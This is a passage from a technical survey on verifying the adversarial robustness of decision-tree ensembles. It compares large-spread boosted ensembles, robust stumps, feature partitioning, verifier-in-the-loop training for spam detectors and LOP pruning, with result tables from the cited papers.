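To compare running times, Calzavara and colleagues trained ordinary boosted ensembles with the same number of trees and nodes as the large-spread ones. The verifiers again ran on different models, but this time of equal size. The table gives the total time in seconds for 500 test instances, as a range over the three budgets.

| Dataset | Norm | Existing verifier, ordinary ensemble | CARVE-GBM, large-spread ensemble |
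|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | L∞ | 172 to 3,448 | 3 to 12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L0 | 23 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L1 | 37 to 74 | 4 to 8 |
| MNIST | L∞ | 1 to 4 | 3 to 13 |
| MNIST | L0 | 23 | 1 |
| MNIST | L1 | 42 to 157 | 3 to 8 |
| Webspam | L∞ | 216 to 2,142 | 4 to 5 |
| Webspam | L0 | 902 | 2 |
| Webspam | L1 | 179 to 424 | 4 to 5 |

CARVE-GBM is usually at least ten times faster than SILVA. The exception is MNIST under L∞, where SILVA took one second and CARVE-GBM took 13 at the smallest budget, and the two were equally fast at the other two budgets. Calzavara and colleagues have no clear explanation for this, but note that some instances of an NP-hard problem are easy.

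A developer might get fast verification on MNIST more simply, by training a smaller ordinary ensemble. At a budget of 0.03, SILVA could only determine the robustness of the ordinary ensemble tuned for accuracy to within ten points either way, but it checked 500 instances on the size-matched ordinary ensemble in three seconds. Whether the smaller ensemble would be less accurate is unclear, because Calzavara and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the size-matched ensembles. Matching the size was not enough on the other two datasets, where SILVA needed 57 minutes for 500 instances on Fashion-MNIST and 36 minutes on Webspam at the largest L∞ budget.

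The speed advantage grows with the number of trees. In a separate test on Fashion-MNIST, with at most 32 leaves per tree, CARVE-GBM was around ten times faster than existing verifiers at the low end and more than 400 times faster for the largest ensembles, which had 125 trees. The existing verifiers had a limit of 30 seconds per instance, so the true ratios may be higher.

### Boosted ensembles against forests

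Calzavara and colleagues also compared the two kinds of large-spread model directly. They retrained the forests of 101 trees with depth 6 and trained boosted ensembles of the same size, with up to 64 leaves per tree. These are the results for the largest L∞ budgets.

| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy, forest | Accuracy, boosted | Robustness, forest | Robustness, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
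| MNIST | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

In 27 comparisons across three datasets, three norms and three budgets, the boosted ensemble was never less accurate, and it was less robust only once, by one point on Fashion-MNIST. On Webspam, the large-spread boosted ensemble was even more accurate than the ordinary forest in the 2023 experiments, which scored 0.94.

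Calzavara and colleagues attribute the improvement to boosting. This is plausible, but the training methods also differ in that LSE alters finished trees, whereas the modified LightGBM avoids conflicts from the start. A forest trained to avoid conflicts from the start might recover some of the lost accuracy, but they did not test one.

### No comparison with robust training

All the ordinary models in these experiments came from standard training, which doesn't account for attackers. The results therefore show that large-spread ensembles are often more robust than models that nobody tried to make robust, but not how they compare with models trained using the many published algorithms for robustness. Calzavara and colleagues regard those algorithms as complementary to the large-spread condition and suggest combining the two, but they have not tested the combination.

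Robust training may not make verification faster. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) compares verification times for forests trained in different ways, including with Groot, a fast robust training algorithm. Ordinary and robustly trained forests took about equally long to verify, and both took roughly ten times as long as boosted ensembles. According to the paper, some of the variation may come from the number and depth of the trees, which were tuned for accuracy and robustness and differed between models.

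If this finding holds more generally, a developer who wants a model that is both robust and fast to verify may need to combine robust training with the large-spread condition. Comparing ordinary, robustly trained and large-spread ensembles on the same data would settle much of this. The comparison would be especially useful if an independent group ran it, because the researchers who developed large-spread ensembles produced all the results for them in this section.

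### The choice of data and budgets

The image datasets pose easier tasks than usual. Telling a 2 from a 6 is much simpler than telling ten digits apart, and ordinary ensembles already do it with 99% accuracy. A restricted model can lose a good deal of flexibility before it becomes less accurate on such a task. The forests lost the most accuracy on REWEMA and Webspam, which are more realistic datasets.

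The datasets also have hundreds of features, far more than many tabular datasets, and the budgets are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.015 is fewer than four of the 256 grey levels in a standard image. The experiments show little about how quickly accuracy would fall with larger budgets.

A robustness score of 0.94 means that the forest is provably robust on 94% of the test images. For new images from the same source, the score is a statistical estimate, not a proof about any one image. A user who needs a guarantee for a new input has to run the verifier on it, which takes a fraction of a second with CARVE. Because the true class of a new input is normally unknown, this check can prove only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

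### Twitter spam

Calzavara and colleagues also tested boosted ensembles on two security datasets with few features. The first, for detecting spam accounts on Twitter, has 15 features, eight of which an attacker can change cheaply, and a test set of 4,000 accounts. The second, for detecting spam links, has 25 features, four of which are cheap to change, and a test set of 63,401 links.

Instead of robustness, they checked the three properties mentioned in the previous section, which limit how far an input's score can move. Let T̂(x) be the total score of the original input x and T̂(z) the score of a changed version z. The properties hold on x under the following conditions:

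- Stability requires |T̂(x) − T̂(z)| ≤ c for every z that differs from x only in one chosen cheap feature.
- Maximum Score Decrease requires T̂(x) − T̂(z) ≤ ι⁻¹(c) for every z that differs from x only in cheap features. Here c is a probability, and ι⁻¹ converts it into a score.
- Small Neighborhood requires |T̂(x) − T̂(z)| ≤ c · ε for every z in which each feature has moved by at most ε of its standard deviations.

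The definition of Maximum Score Decrease lets the attacker change all the easy-to-manipulate features together, but in the experiments the attacker could change only one at a time. The Stability experiments tested one feature per dataset, such as the number of daily tweets.

| Dataset | Property | Accuracy (change from ordinary) | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Stability | 0.95 (0.00) | 3 seconds |
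| Accounts | Maximum Score Decrease | 0.94 (−0.01) | 1 second |
| Accounts | Small Neighborhood | 0.93 (−0.02) | 1 second |
| Links | Stability | 0.97 (−0.02) | 12 seconds |
| Links | Maximum Score Decrease | 0.99 (0.00) | 8 seconds |
| Links | Small Neighborhood | 0.99 (0.00) | 4 seconds |

Every test instance satisfied every property. The F1 score, which combines the share of spam the model catches with the share of its spam warnings that are correct, fell by at most three points. On the links dataset, the large-spread ensembles at first recognised spam poorly, so Calzavara and colleagues also tuned how heavily training weighted the spam examples.

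The result for Small Neighborhood on links is the best evidence that the method can work with few features. The attacker can move every feature by 1.5 standard deviations, so thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be more than three standard deviations apart. Accuracy did not fall, even though this restriction allows very few trees to share a feature.

The perfect scores are less impressive because the limits are loose. Calzavara and colleagues took the limits from the earlier research that proposed the properties. LightGBM converts the total score into a probability with the logistic function, so one can calculate what each limit permits.

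| Property | Largest permitted change in score | Example of a permitted change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 8 | from 98.2% to 1.8% |
| Maximum Score Decrease | 3.89 | from 98% to 50% |
| Small Neighborhood, accounts | 5 | from 92% to 8% |
| Small Neighborhood, links | 15 | from 99.94% to 0.06% |

Only the limit for Maximum Score Decrease usefully protects confident predictions. If the model gives an account a spam probability above 98%, an attacker cannot bring it below 50% by changing one feature that is cheap to change. Under the other limits, an attacker can turn a confident prediction of spam into a confident prediction of not spam.

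The large-spread condition itself largely accounts for Stability. Only one tree may use the chosen feature, so changing that feature can move the total score by no more than the difference between the tree's highest and lowest leaves. A boosted ensemble normally adds up many small scores, so a single tree is unlikely to shift the total by 8. The same reasoning applies to Maximum Score Decrease when the attacker can change only one cheap feature. Ordinary ensembles have no such built-in limit, but they might also satisfy the properties on most inputs. Calzavara and colleagues could not check this because no existing verifier handled the properties directly.

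## Which other training restrictions make verification easier?

Calzavara and colleagues conclude their work on boosted ensembles by proposing a search for restrictions other than the large-spread condition, some of which already existed. Developers can limit every tree to a single comparison, which makes certain checks easy even when many trees use the same feature. They can give trees separate features, so that an attacker who changes only a few features can affect only a minority of the votes. They can also run a slow verifier during training and repair the model until it finds no violation.

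### Trees with a single comparison

A tree of depth one, or stump, compares one feature with one threshold and returns one of two scores. Several stumps may compare the same feature with nearby thresholds, so a boosted ensemble of stumps is usually not large-spread. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) shows that such an ensemble is still easy to verify under L∞.

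The total score splits into one part per feature. Let F(x) be the total score, y the true class (+1 or −1), Sⱼ the set of stumps that test feature j, and fₛ the score of stump s. The lowest value of y·F that an attacker with budget k can produce is

min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ k of y·F(x + δ) = Σⱼ [ min over |δⱼ| ≤ k of Σ over s in Sⱼ of y·fₛ(xⱼ + δⱼ) ].

An L∞ attacker may move each feature by up to k independently of the others, so in an ensemble of stumps the verifier can find the worst change to each feature separately. For each feature, it sorts the thresholds, adds up the scores in every reachable interval between them and keeps the lowest sum. With T stumps, this takes O(T log T) time.

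Take three stumps, the input (4, 7) with true class +1, and a budget of 2.

| Stump | Score at or below the threshold | Score above it | Score on the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: x₁ against 3 | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| B: x₁ against 5 | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| C: x₂ against 6 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The total is 10. The attacker can move x₁ to any value from 2 to 6. A and B together give 3 when x₁ is at most 3, 8 when it is between 3 and 5, and 2 when it is above 5. The lowest of these is 2 and the lowest score for x₂ is −1, so the worst total is 1 and the ensemble is robust on this input. Adding up the worst score of each stump separately would give −2 − 1 − 1 = −4. This bound is too low to prove robustness because it combines scores that require x₁ to be both at most 3 and above 5.

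The large-spread condition also shows why this works. A and B can be merged into one tree with three leaves, one for each interval of x₁. Once the trees for each feature are merged this way, no two trees share a feature, so the merged ensemble is large-spread for any budget. This doesn't work for deeper trees, because merging all the trees that overlap in some feature can produce one exponentially large tree.

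### The cost of stumps and the cost of robust training

An ensemble of stumps is a sum of functions that each use one feature, so it cannot express a rule such as "many links are suspicious only if the account is new".

Andriushchenko and Hein also train their stumps to be robust, which is a separate step from making them easy to verify. Ordinary boosting chooses each new stump to reduce the loss on the training data. Andriushchenko and Hein instead reduce the loss after the worst permitted change to each training instance:

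Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ k of exp(−yᵢ·F(xᵢ + δ)).

The loss is largest where yᵢ·F is lowest, and the per-feature check finds that point exactly. For a fixed feature and threshold, the sum is a convex function of the new stump's two scores, so a simple numerical search finds the best pair. The algorithm tries up to 2n thresholds for every feature, where n is the number of training instances, so its running time grows with n².

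The experiments let us separate the two drawbacks. Each table cell gives the error rate, in percent, on unperturbed data and then under attack. The trees have depth 4.

| Dataset | Budget | Ordinary stumps | Robust stumps | Ordinary trees | Robust trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 2.9 / 98.5 | 5.1 / 10.9 | 0.7 / 81.0 | 0.7 / 6.6 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 24.7 / 54.5 | 27.3 / 31.8 | 22.7 / 55.2 | 27.3 / 35.7 |
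| cod-rna | 0.025 | 4.7 / 42.8 | 11.2 / 22.6 | 3.4 / 37.6 | 6.9 / 21.3 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 1.7 / 99.9 | 3.0 / 9.2 | 0.4 / 89.6 | 0.7 / 3.8 |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 2.4 / 100 | 5.7 / 10.8 | 1.7 / 99.8 | 3.6 / 8.0 |

On these datasets, replacing ordinary trees with ordinary stumps adds 0.7 to 2.2 points of error. Training the stumps robustly adds another 1.3 to 6.5 points. The ordinary stumps are easy to verify but almost useless under attack. On the breast cancer dataset, the quick check shows that an attacker can make them misclassify nearly every instance they would otherwise get right.

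Calzavara and colleagues tested large-spread ensembles on the same pair of digits, so the two methods can be roughly compared. Their boosted ensemble had a robustness score of 0.97 at a budget of 0.03. The robust trees scored 0.96 at a budget of 0.3, which is ten times larger if both teams scaled the pixels from 0 to 1. The test splits and tuning differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that large-spread ensembles, which gain robustness as a by-product, are much less robust than trees trained for robustness can be. At a budget of 0.3, at most two trees of a large-spread ensemble could use any one pixel.

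### A quick bound for deeper trees

For deeper trees, the exact worst case is impractical to compute during training, so Andriushchenko and Hein bound it by finding the most harmful reachable leaf in each tree separately and adding up the scores, as in the sum of −4 above. This sum is never higher than the true worst-case score, so every instance it certifies is robust. They train each new tree against this bound and then prune it from the leaves upwards, so that the bound on the training loss improves with every added tree.

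The bound ignores conflicts between trees and, as expected, is loose for ordinary trees. On cod-rna, the bound on error under attack is 47.1%, while the exact figure from a mixed-integer program is 37.6%. For the robust trees, the two figures differ by at most half a percentage point on all eight datasets. For trees trained on a mixture of normal and attacked instances (adversarial training), the gap is at most 0.8 points.

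This qualifies the previous section's 2025 finding that robustly trained forests take about as long to verify as ordinary ones. Robust training may not shorten an exact search, but in these experiments it made one unnecessary for almost all instances, because a single pass through each tree was enough to verify them.

The placement of the robust model's thresholds may explain this. On the digits 2 and 6, nearly all of them lie between 0.3 and 0.7. More than 80% of the pixels in this dataset are exactly 0 or 1, and changing such a pixel by 0.3 cannot move it past those thresholds. An attacker can therefore reach few harmful leaves, so there are few conflicts for the bound to miss. Ordinary training places many thresholds close to 0 or 1, where a tiny change is enough to move a pixel past them.

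### Stumps under other norms

Wang and colleagues worked out how the difficulty of exact verification depends on the norm.

| Model | L∞ | L0 | L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | linear time | linear time | linear time |
| Boosted stumps | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Boosted deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

For L0, the verifier computes how far each feature can lower the score if the attacker sets it to any value, then sorts these drops and takes the largest. In the example above, x₁ can lower the total by 6 and x₂ by 3. An attacker who changes one feature leaves a total of 4, and one who changes both leaves 1, so neither succeeds. Under L1 and L2, the features share one budget, and the attacker faces the same knapsack problem as with a large-spread boosted ensemble.

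Later papers sometimes describe these results imprecisely. The 2023 paper on large-spread forests cites Wang and colleagues for the claim that verification mostly remains hard for stumps. This is true of boosted stumps under L1 and L2, but not under L0 or L∞. In the 2021 journal version of their work on feature partitioning, Calzavara and colleagues say verification is feasible for forests of stumps, but they do not name a norm. The result they cite covers only L∞.

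For majority-vote forests, the broader statement still appears to be true. Each stump has one vote, so a program can go through the features one at a time and tabulate the smallest change needed to gain each possible number of votes. The table has only about as many columns as there are stumps. As with CARVE, equal votes remove the hard part of the knapsack problem. This is an inference from the problem's structure, not a published theorem.

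To verify boosted stumps against L1 perturbations, Wang and colleagues use dynamic programming with rounded distances, much as CARVE-GBM later did. On 20 stumps robustly trained to distinguish the digits 2 and 6, this method gave an error under attack of 9.69%, compared with the exact value of 9.64%, and ran 82 times faster than the mixed-integer program.

They also found that robustness under L∞ may be of little use against an L0 attacker. When they tested ensembles trained with Andriushchenko and Hein's method, an attacker who could set one feature to any value raised the error to 26% on the digits, 96% on breast cancer and 100% on diabetes.

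Training directly for L1 robustness helps against L1 attacks but sacrifices more accuracy. With 40 stumps distinguishing the digits 2 and 6 and an L1 budget of 1, it cut the error under attack from 99.5% to 33.5% but raised the error on unperturbed images from 2.8% to 7.7%. With five trees of depth 5 distinguishing sandals from sneakers, it raised the error on unperturbed images from 4.7% to 18.7%, and the ensemble still misclassified 65% of the images under attack.

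Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, instead use randomized smoothing to get guarantees under these norms. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input and uses the model's typical response as the prediction, which changes little when the input changes little. For most models, that response can only be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, but Horváth and colleagues compute it exactly for stumps, which makes the guarantee certain. The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, so a developer has to deploy that model rather than the original stumps.

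### Giving trees separate features

Feature partitioning limits how many trees use each feature, to defend against an attacker who can change a few features by any amount. To protect against changes to b features, Calzavara and colleagues randomly divide the features into 2b + 1 groups of roughly equal size and train one tree on each group. The attacker can change features in at most b groups, so the votes of at least b + 1 trees don't change.

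With b = 2, there are five groups and five trees.

| Correct votes before the attack | Correct votes if two of them flip | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | certainly robust |
| 4 | 2 | undecided |
| 3 | 1 | undecided |

The last two rows are undecided because the attacker may be unable to flip two of the correct trees. The method therefore guarantees that most trees keep their votes, but not that the forest's prediction stays the same. If one tree was already wrong, two flipped votes are enough to change the result.

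Five trees trained on a fifth of the features each make a weak forest. Calzavara and colleagues therefore repeat the division r times with new random groups and combine all r(2b + 1) trees. An attacker who changes k features now reaches at most rk trees. If w trees are wrong before the attack, the forest is certainly robust when

w + rk < r(2b + 1)/2.

For k = b, this simplifies to w < r/2. A forest of 100 trees with b = 2 and r = 20 passes the test only if at most nine trees are wrong. A forest trained for a stronger attacker can pass with more wrong trees. With b = 5 and r = 9, the forest has 99 trees, and up to 31 may be wrong when the attacker changes two features.

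Calzavara and colleagues make the count more precise by following the input's path through each tree. Changing a feature can affect a tree only if that path tests the feature and the change moves its value toward a tested threshold. For each feature, the program counts the correct trees that an attacker could affect by raising the value and, separately, by lowering it. It then adds up the k largest counts, using only one direction per feature. A slower method tries every set of k features and counts each affected tree once. Only the instances that neither method certifies need an exact search through all relevant thresholds. In the 2021 version of their paper, they report that this sequence can cut the total running time by a factor of ten to a hundred.

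On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, the fast count certified 82% of test instances against two changed features for a forest with b = 2, compared with an exact robustness score of 87%. With b = 5, the figures were 89% and 90%. With b = 1, the exact score was 67%, but the count certified nothing because two changed features can affect up to 66 of the 99 trees, which is a majority.

The next table gives the forests' accuracy on Spambase, a spam dataset with 57 features. All of them have about 100 trees.

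| Forest | No attack | One feature changed | Two features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Random subspaces | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Partitioned, b = 2 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Partitioned, b = 5 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The random-subspace method gives each tree a random 20% of the features, without any guarantee. Most of the gain in robustness therefore comes from limiting the features each tree can use. Strictly dividing the features adds at most seven more points of robustness and provides the guarantee about the votes. However, it lowers accuracy on unperturbed data by five to ten points relative to the ordinary forest, and it requires a dataset whose useful information is spread over many features.

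In a forest with a single division, no two trees share a feature, so CARVE can verify it exactly, even under L0. Adding divisions gives up this property but makes the forest stronger. On the breast cancer dataset with b = 2, increasing the divisions from one to 30 raised accuracy with two features changed from 0.80 to 0.87.

### A verifier inside the training loop

In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) do all the verification during training. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who developed the clique method.) Their models satisfy properties for every possible input, whereas the other methods in this section check one input at a time. This matters for security because spammers change their behaviour and new inputs may differ from the test data.

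Two of their five properties are Stability and Small Neighborhood, which Calzavara and colleagues later checked around individual inputs. The other three are as follows.

| Property | What must hold for every input |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising a chosen feature never lowers the score (or never raises it) |
| High Confidence | Changing features that are cheap to manipulate cannot turn a spam prediction made with at least 98% confidence into a benign one |
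| Redundancy | Such a prediction also survives changes to several cheap features, unless the attacker changes at least one in every group of a specified set |

For example, a Twitter account with more followers should never look more suspicious, all else being equal, because followers cost a spammer money.

The method starts from boosted trees and rewrites each leaf as a rule, so that the total score is the sum over all rules whose conditions hold. It then works in rounds:

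1. It adds a tree to the model.
2. An integer program searches for a pair of inputs that violates a property. If no such pair exists, the property holds for all inputs.
3. If the program finds a pair, the method adds a constraint on the rules' scores that forbids this violation.
4. It retrains the model under all the constraints collected so far and returns to step 2.
5. Once every property holds, the next round begins with another tree.

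In one example, the model has to detect websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency. Its score should rise when a site runs more background processes, but the integer program finds a site with three processes that scores lower than an otherwise identical site with one. The new constraint requires the first site to score at least as high as the second. It also covers all other pairs of inputs that satisfy the same rules as these two, so each repair removes a class of violations.

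The loop always ends, but it may end in failure if no scores satisfy all the constraints. Chen and colleagues obtained a model for all 15 combinations of dataset and property they tried. These are the results for detecting spam accounts on Twitter.

| Enforced property | Spam accounts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary XGBoost) | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Stability | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| High Confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% |
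| Redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% |
| Small Neighborhood | 83.9% | 2.5% |
| Monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| All five | 81.6% | 2.4% |

Part of the loss in the last row may come from fewer rounds of boosting, since that model had six and the others had ten. For Monotonicity alone, XGBoost's built-in option does better, detecting 86.7% of spam accounts with a 2.7% false alarm rate. On the cryptocurrency dataset, enforcing four properties together raised the false alarm rate from 0.3% to 3.2%, but the model still detected every malicious site.

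This method doesn't make the integer program fast in the worst case. Even for small models, with at most ten trees of depth 5, training took a median of 29 hours on the account data and three days on a larger dataset of spam links. Ordinary XGBoost took one minute. But the proof already covers new inputs, so nobody has to run a verifier on them.

Other researchers have used a verifier during training purely to improve robustness. Calzavara and colleagues describe Meta-Silvae, a genetic algorithm by Ranzato and others that evolves decision trees for accuracy and robustness, and measures robustness by exact verification. It rewards robust trees but, unlike the repair loop, does not require them to satisfy a property on every input.

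When only one tree uses the chosen feature, as in the large-spread ensembles of the previous section, a verifier can check stability without a loop or a solver. If that tree's highest and lowest leaf scores are close enough, stability holds for every input.

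## How far can pruning shrink an ensemble, and how much faster is verification?

Pruning puts no restrictions on training. A developer trains an accurate ensemble, removes the parts that contribute little, and gives the smaller model to a general verifier such as SILVA, Veritas or the mixed-integer program. One recent pruning method is LOP, which Devos, Martens and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Compressing tree ensembles through Level-wise Optimization and Pruning*. Laurens Devos, Wannes Meert and Jesse Davis, who worked on LOP, also built Veritas. LOP made boosted ensembles about 50 times smaller and lowered performance by about 0.6 percentage points. There is less evidence on how much verification time this saves.

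### Fewer combinations, but no polynomial bound

A general verifier searches combinations of leaves, one from each tree, so K trees with n leaves each have nᴷ combinations. The table shows how this number changes when pruning removes 98% of the leaves from an ensemble of 100 trees. The change depends on how the remaining leaves are distributed among the trees.

| Ensemble | Leaves in total | Combinations |
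|---|---|---|
| 100 trees with 64 leaves | 6,400 | about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ |
| 64 trees with 2 leaves | 128 | about 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 16 trees with 8 leaves | 128 | about 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2 trees with 64 leaves | 128 | 4,096 |

The last three ensembles are the same size, but removing whole trees reduces the number of combinations far more than trimming every tree. This number is only a rough guide to difficulty, because the ensemble of 64 two-leaf trees (stumps) has the most combinations of the three but is easy to verify under L∞.

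Pruning doesn't change the worst-case complexity of verification, because the pruned model is still an arbitrary tree ensemble. Suppose a verifier's worst-case running time doubles with every 10 leaves, and pruning always removes 98% of them. The time then doubles with every 500 leaves of the original ensemble. Any particular model becomes much faster to verify, but the growth is still exponential. Pruning also isn't guaranteed to remove 98% of the leaves, or any at all, without harming accuracy. Large-spread forests, by contrast, have a polynomial bound on verification time.

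### How LOP works

LOP searches for a much smaller ensemble that loses less than 0.5 percentage points of performance on validation data held out from training. *Tree Ensemble Compression for Interpretability* (Devos, Oruç and colleagues, 2024) describes how an earlier version of the method prunes an ensemble.

The method goes through the ensemble from the roots downwards, one level at a time. Each node n at the current level is the top of a subtree. Let fₙ(x) be the leaf value that the input x reaches in this subtree, or 0 if x does not pass through n. Let 1ₙ(x) be 1 if x passes through n and 0 otherwise. The method gives each subtree a coefficient cₙ and a bias bₙ, so that the ensemble's total score becomes

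F(x) = b₀ + Σₙ [ cₙ·fₙ(x) + bₙ·1ₙ(x) ].

(Branches that end above the current level still contribute their leaf values.) It then chooses the coefficients and biases by logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which means minimising

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ·F(xᵢ))) + λ·Σₙ ( |cₙ| + |bₙ| ).

The first sum measures how badly the ensemble fits the training data, with yᵢ as the true class, +1 or −1. The second sum is the penalty, and λ sets its weight. An L1 penalty tends to make some coefficients exactly zero, because its pull towards zero is equally strong however small a coefficient becomes. The pull of a squared penalty weakens near zero, so it would leave many small coefficients.

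The fitted values determine what happens to each subtree:

- If cₙ is zero, a single leaf with the value bₙ replaces the whole subtree.
- If cₙ is zero at a root, the tree disappears. Every input passes through every root, so the tree's bias becomes part of the constant b₀.
- If cₙ is not zero, the subtree stays, and each of its leaf values v becomes cₙ·v + bₙ.

The method then moves down one level and repeats the fit on what remains. It fits all the trees together, so when it removes a subtree from one tree, it can adjust leaf values in the others to compensate.

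The problem at each level is convex, so standard software can find the best solution. For 100 trees, the first level has only 100 coefficients and one constant. Lower levels have more nodes, but pruning may have removed some trees by then. Because each level starts from what the previous levels left, the final ensemble may not be the smallest possible.

A larger λ removes more subtrees but eventually harms accuracy, so the validation limit on accuracy loss determines how far the pruning goes. The limit applies only to the net loss. On 1,000 validation instances, a pruned model could get 24 wrong that the original got right, correct 20 of the original's errors, and lose only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. *PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) therefore distinguishes accuracy from fidelity, the share of inputs on which the pruned model makes the same prediction as the original. It counts LOP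 among the methods that aim for accuracy and do not guarantee that predictions stay the same.

### One pruning step on two trees

Suppose a boosted ensemble consists of two trees and predicts +1 if the total score is positive.

- Tree A compares x₁ with 10. Its left leaf has the score −0.20. Its right child compares x₂ with 5 and has leaves with scores 0.08 and 0.12.
- Tree B compares x₂ with 6 and has leaves with scores −0.09 and 0.09.

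The roots' children are three leaves and one subtree, which compares x₂ with 5. The subtree's two leaves have similar scores, so it is a natural candidate for removal. The next table shows the total scores of four training instances before and after a leaf with the score 0.10 replaces the subtree. The last column gives the scores when the leaves of tree B also change, to −0.11 and 0.11.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | True class | Original score | Subtree replaced | Subtree replaced and B refitted |
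|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | −1 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.31 |
| (6, 8) | −1 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| (14, 3) | −1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| (14, 8) | +1 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Replacing the subtree alone makes the ensemble misclassify the third instance. Refitting tree B corrects this because B also tests x₂ and can make the distinction the subtree used to make.

Pruning barely raises the first sum in the objective, from 2.480 to 2.481, but it reduces the penalty much more. To calculate the penalty, we can write each leaf as a bias equal to its score. The original ensemble has three such biases and a coefficient of 1 for the subtree, which add up to 0.20 + 1 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 1.38. After pruning, the total is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.11 + 0.11 = 0.52. The pruned version is therefore better whenever λ is above about 0.0012. An optimiser would adjust the scores further, but with the same trade-off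 between the first sum and the penalty.

The ensemble now has four leaves instead of five, and four combinations of leaves instead of six. It still predicts the right class for all four training instances, but it does not match the original on every input. For the input (14, 5.5), the score changes from 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.03 to 0.10 − 0.11 = −0.01, so the predicted class changes from +1 to −1. Nothing in the fit penalized this change, since no training instance has a value of x₂ between 5 and 6.

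### Why earlier methods remove less

Earlier methods mostly work with either whole trees or individual leaves. Individual contribution, a standard method of the first type, ranks trees by how much they contribute and keeps the best. This can work very well for random forests, whose trees are trained independently on the same task and so are largely redundant. *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Forest Pruning* compares pruned and full regression forests on 19 datasets, 16 of them synthetic. In most scenarios, at least one pruning method matched or beat the full forest with a small fraction of its trees. Fewer trees are likely to be redundant in a boosted ensemble, because each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. A method that selects whole trees also has to keep all of a tree's branches even if only one is useful.

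Global refinement refits all the leaf values together, using a penalty on their squares, and repeatedly merges neighbouring leaves with similar values. Replacing a subtree of eight leaves with a single leaf takes seven merges, whereas LOP needs only one coefficient to become zero.

A sparsity penalty on individual nodes has a similar drawback. *Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017) describes a method that gives every node its own weight and uses an L1 penalty to set many of them to zero. The method can delete a comparison only if all the nodes below it have a weight of zero, which means 14 weights for the comparison at the root of a full subtree with eight leaves.

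LRL1 combines the two levels by refitting leaf values and using an L1 penalty to remove trees, but it removes only whole trees. ForestPrune, the closest competitor to LOP, can cut trees at different depths, but by default it keeps each tree symmetric, as Vu and Watson (2026) point out in *Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles*. If one branch of a tree needs five comparisons and the others need only one, ForestPrune must use a single depth for all of them. LOP can keep the long branch and shorten the rest.

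### How much LOP removes

In their conference slides, Devos and colleagues report results for XGBoost models on 14 two-class datasets. They trained several models on each dataset, with different depths, numbers of trees and learning rates, and compressed each one with five methods.

| Method | Compression ratio | Performance lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LRL1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Individual contribution | 5.1 | 0.4 |
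| Global refinement | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| ForestPrune | 33.4 | 0.4 |
| LOP | 50 | 0.6 |

LOP's loss slightly exceeds the 0.5-point limit, presumably because the limit applies to the validation data and the table shows performance on other data.

According to the paper's abstract, LOP's compression factors are "often 10 to 100 times better" than those of competing methods. In the table, LOP's compression ratio is about 33 times that of LRL1, which fits the claim, and just under 10 times that of individual contribution, which nearly does. It is six times that of global refinement but only one and a half times that of ForestPrune. The advantage may be larger on individual datasets or on random forests, which the table does not cover.

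A high compression ratio is also less impressive if the original model was needlessly large. The 2024 experiments addressed this by trying 160 training settings on each of 15 datasets and compressing only models from a selection of up to 20 good ones. Devos and colleagues concluded from the results that the last small improvement in performance often requires a much larger model, which would explain how an ensemble can lose 98% of its size and still perform almost as well.

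*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar result for another method, which compressed boosted ensembles of 500 depth-7 trees by a factor of more than 100 with only small losses in accuracy on 25 datasets. These ensembles typically have around 100,000 nodes before compression.

How one counts leaves also matters for verification. In a 2024 example, Devos and colleagues count both the remaining leaves (five) and those with nonzero values (three). A zero-valued leaf may need no storage, but a verifier still has to consider it, because an attacker may be able to change an input so that it reaches that leaf. A compression ratio based only on nonzero leaves would therefore overstate how much smaller the search becomes.

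### An independent comparison

Vu and Watson tested LOP and ForestPrune against several other compression methods on 18 datasets. They started from forests of 250 trees with a maximum depth of 15 and boosted ensembles of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 6. They compared the best models that fit into 10 or 100 kilobytes, sizes suitable for very small devices, instead of limiting the loss of accuracy. At 10 kilobytes, the compressed forests were roughly 1,000 times smaller than the originals, and the compressed boosted ensembles were roughly 100 times smaller.

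The ranks in the table are averages over all 18 datasets, and lower is better. They compare seven methods for forests and six for boosted ensembles. Each loss is the largest drop in accuracy on any of the eight classification datasets, in percentage points.

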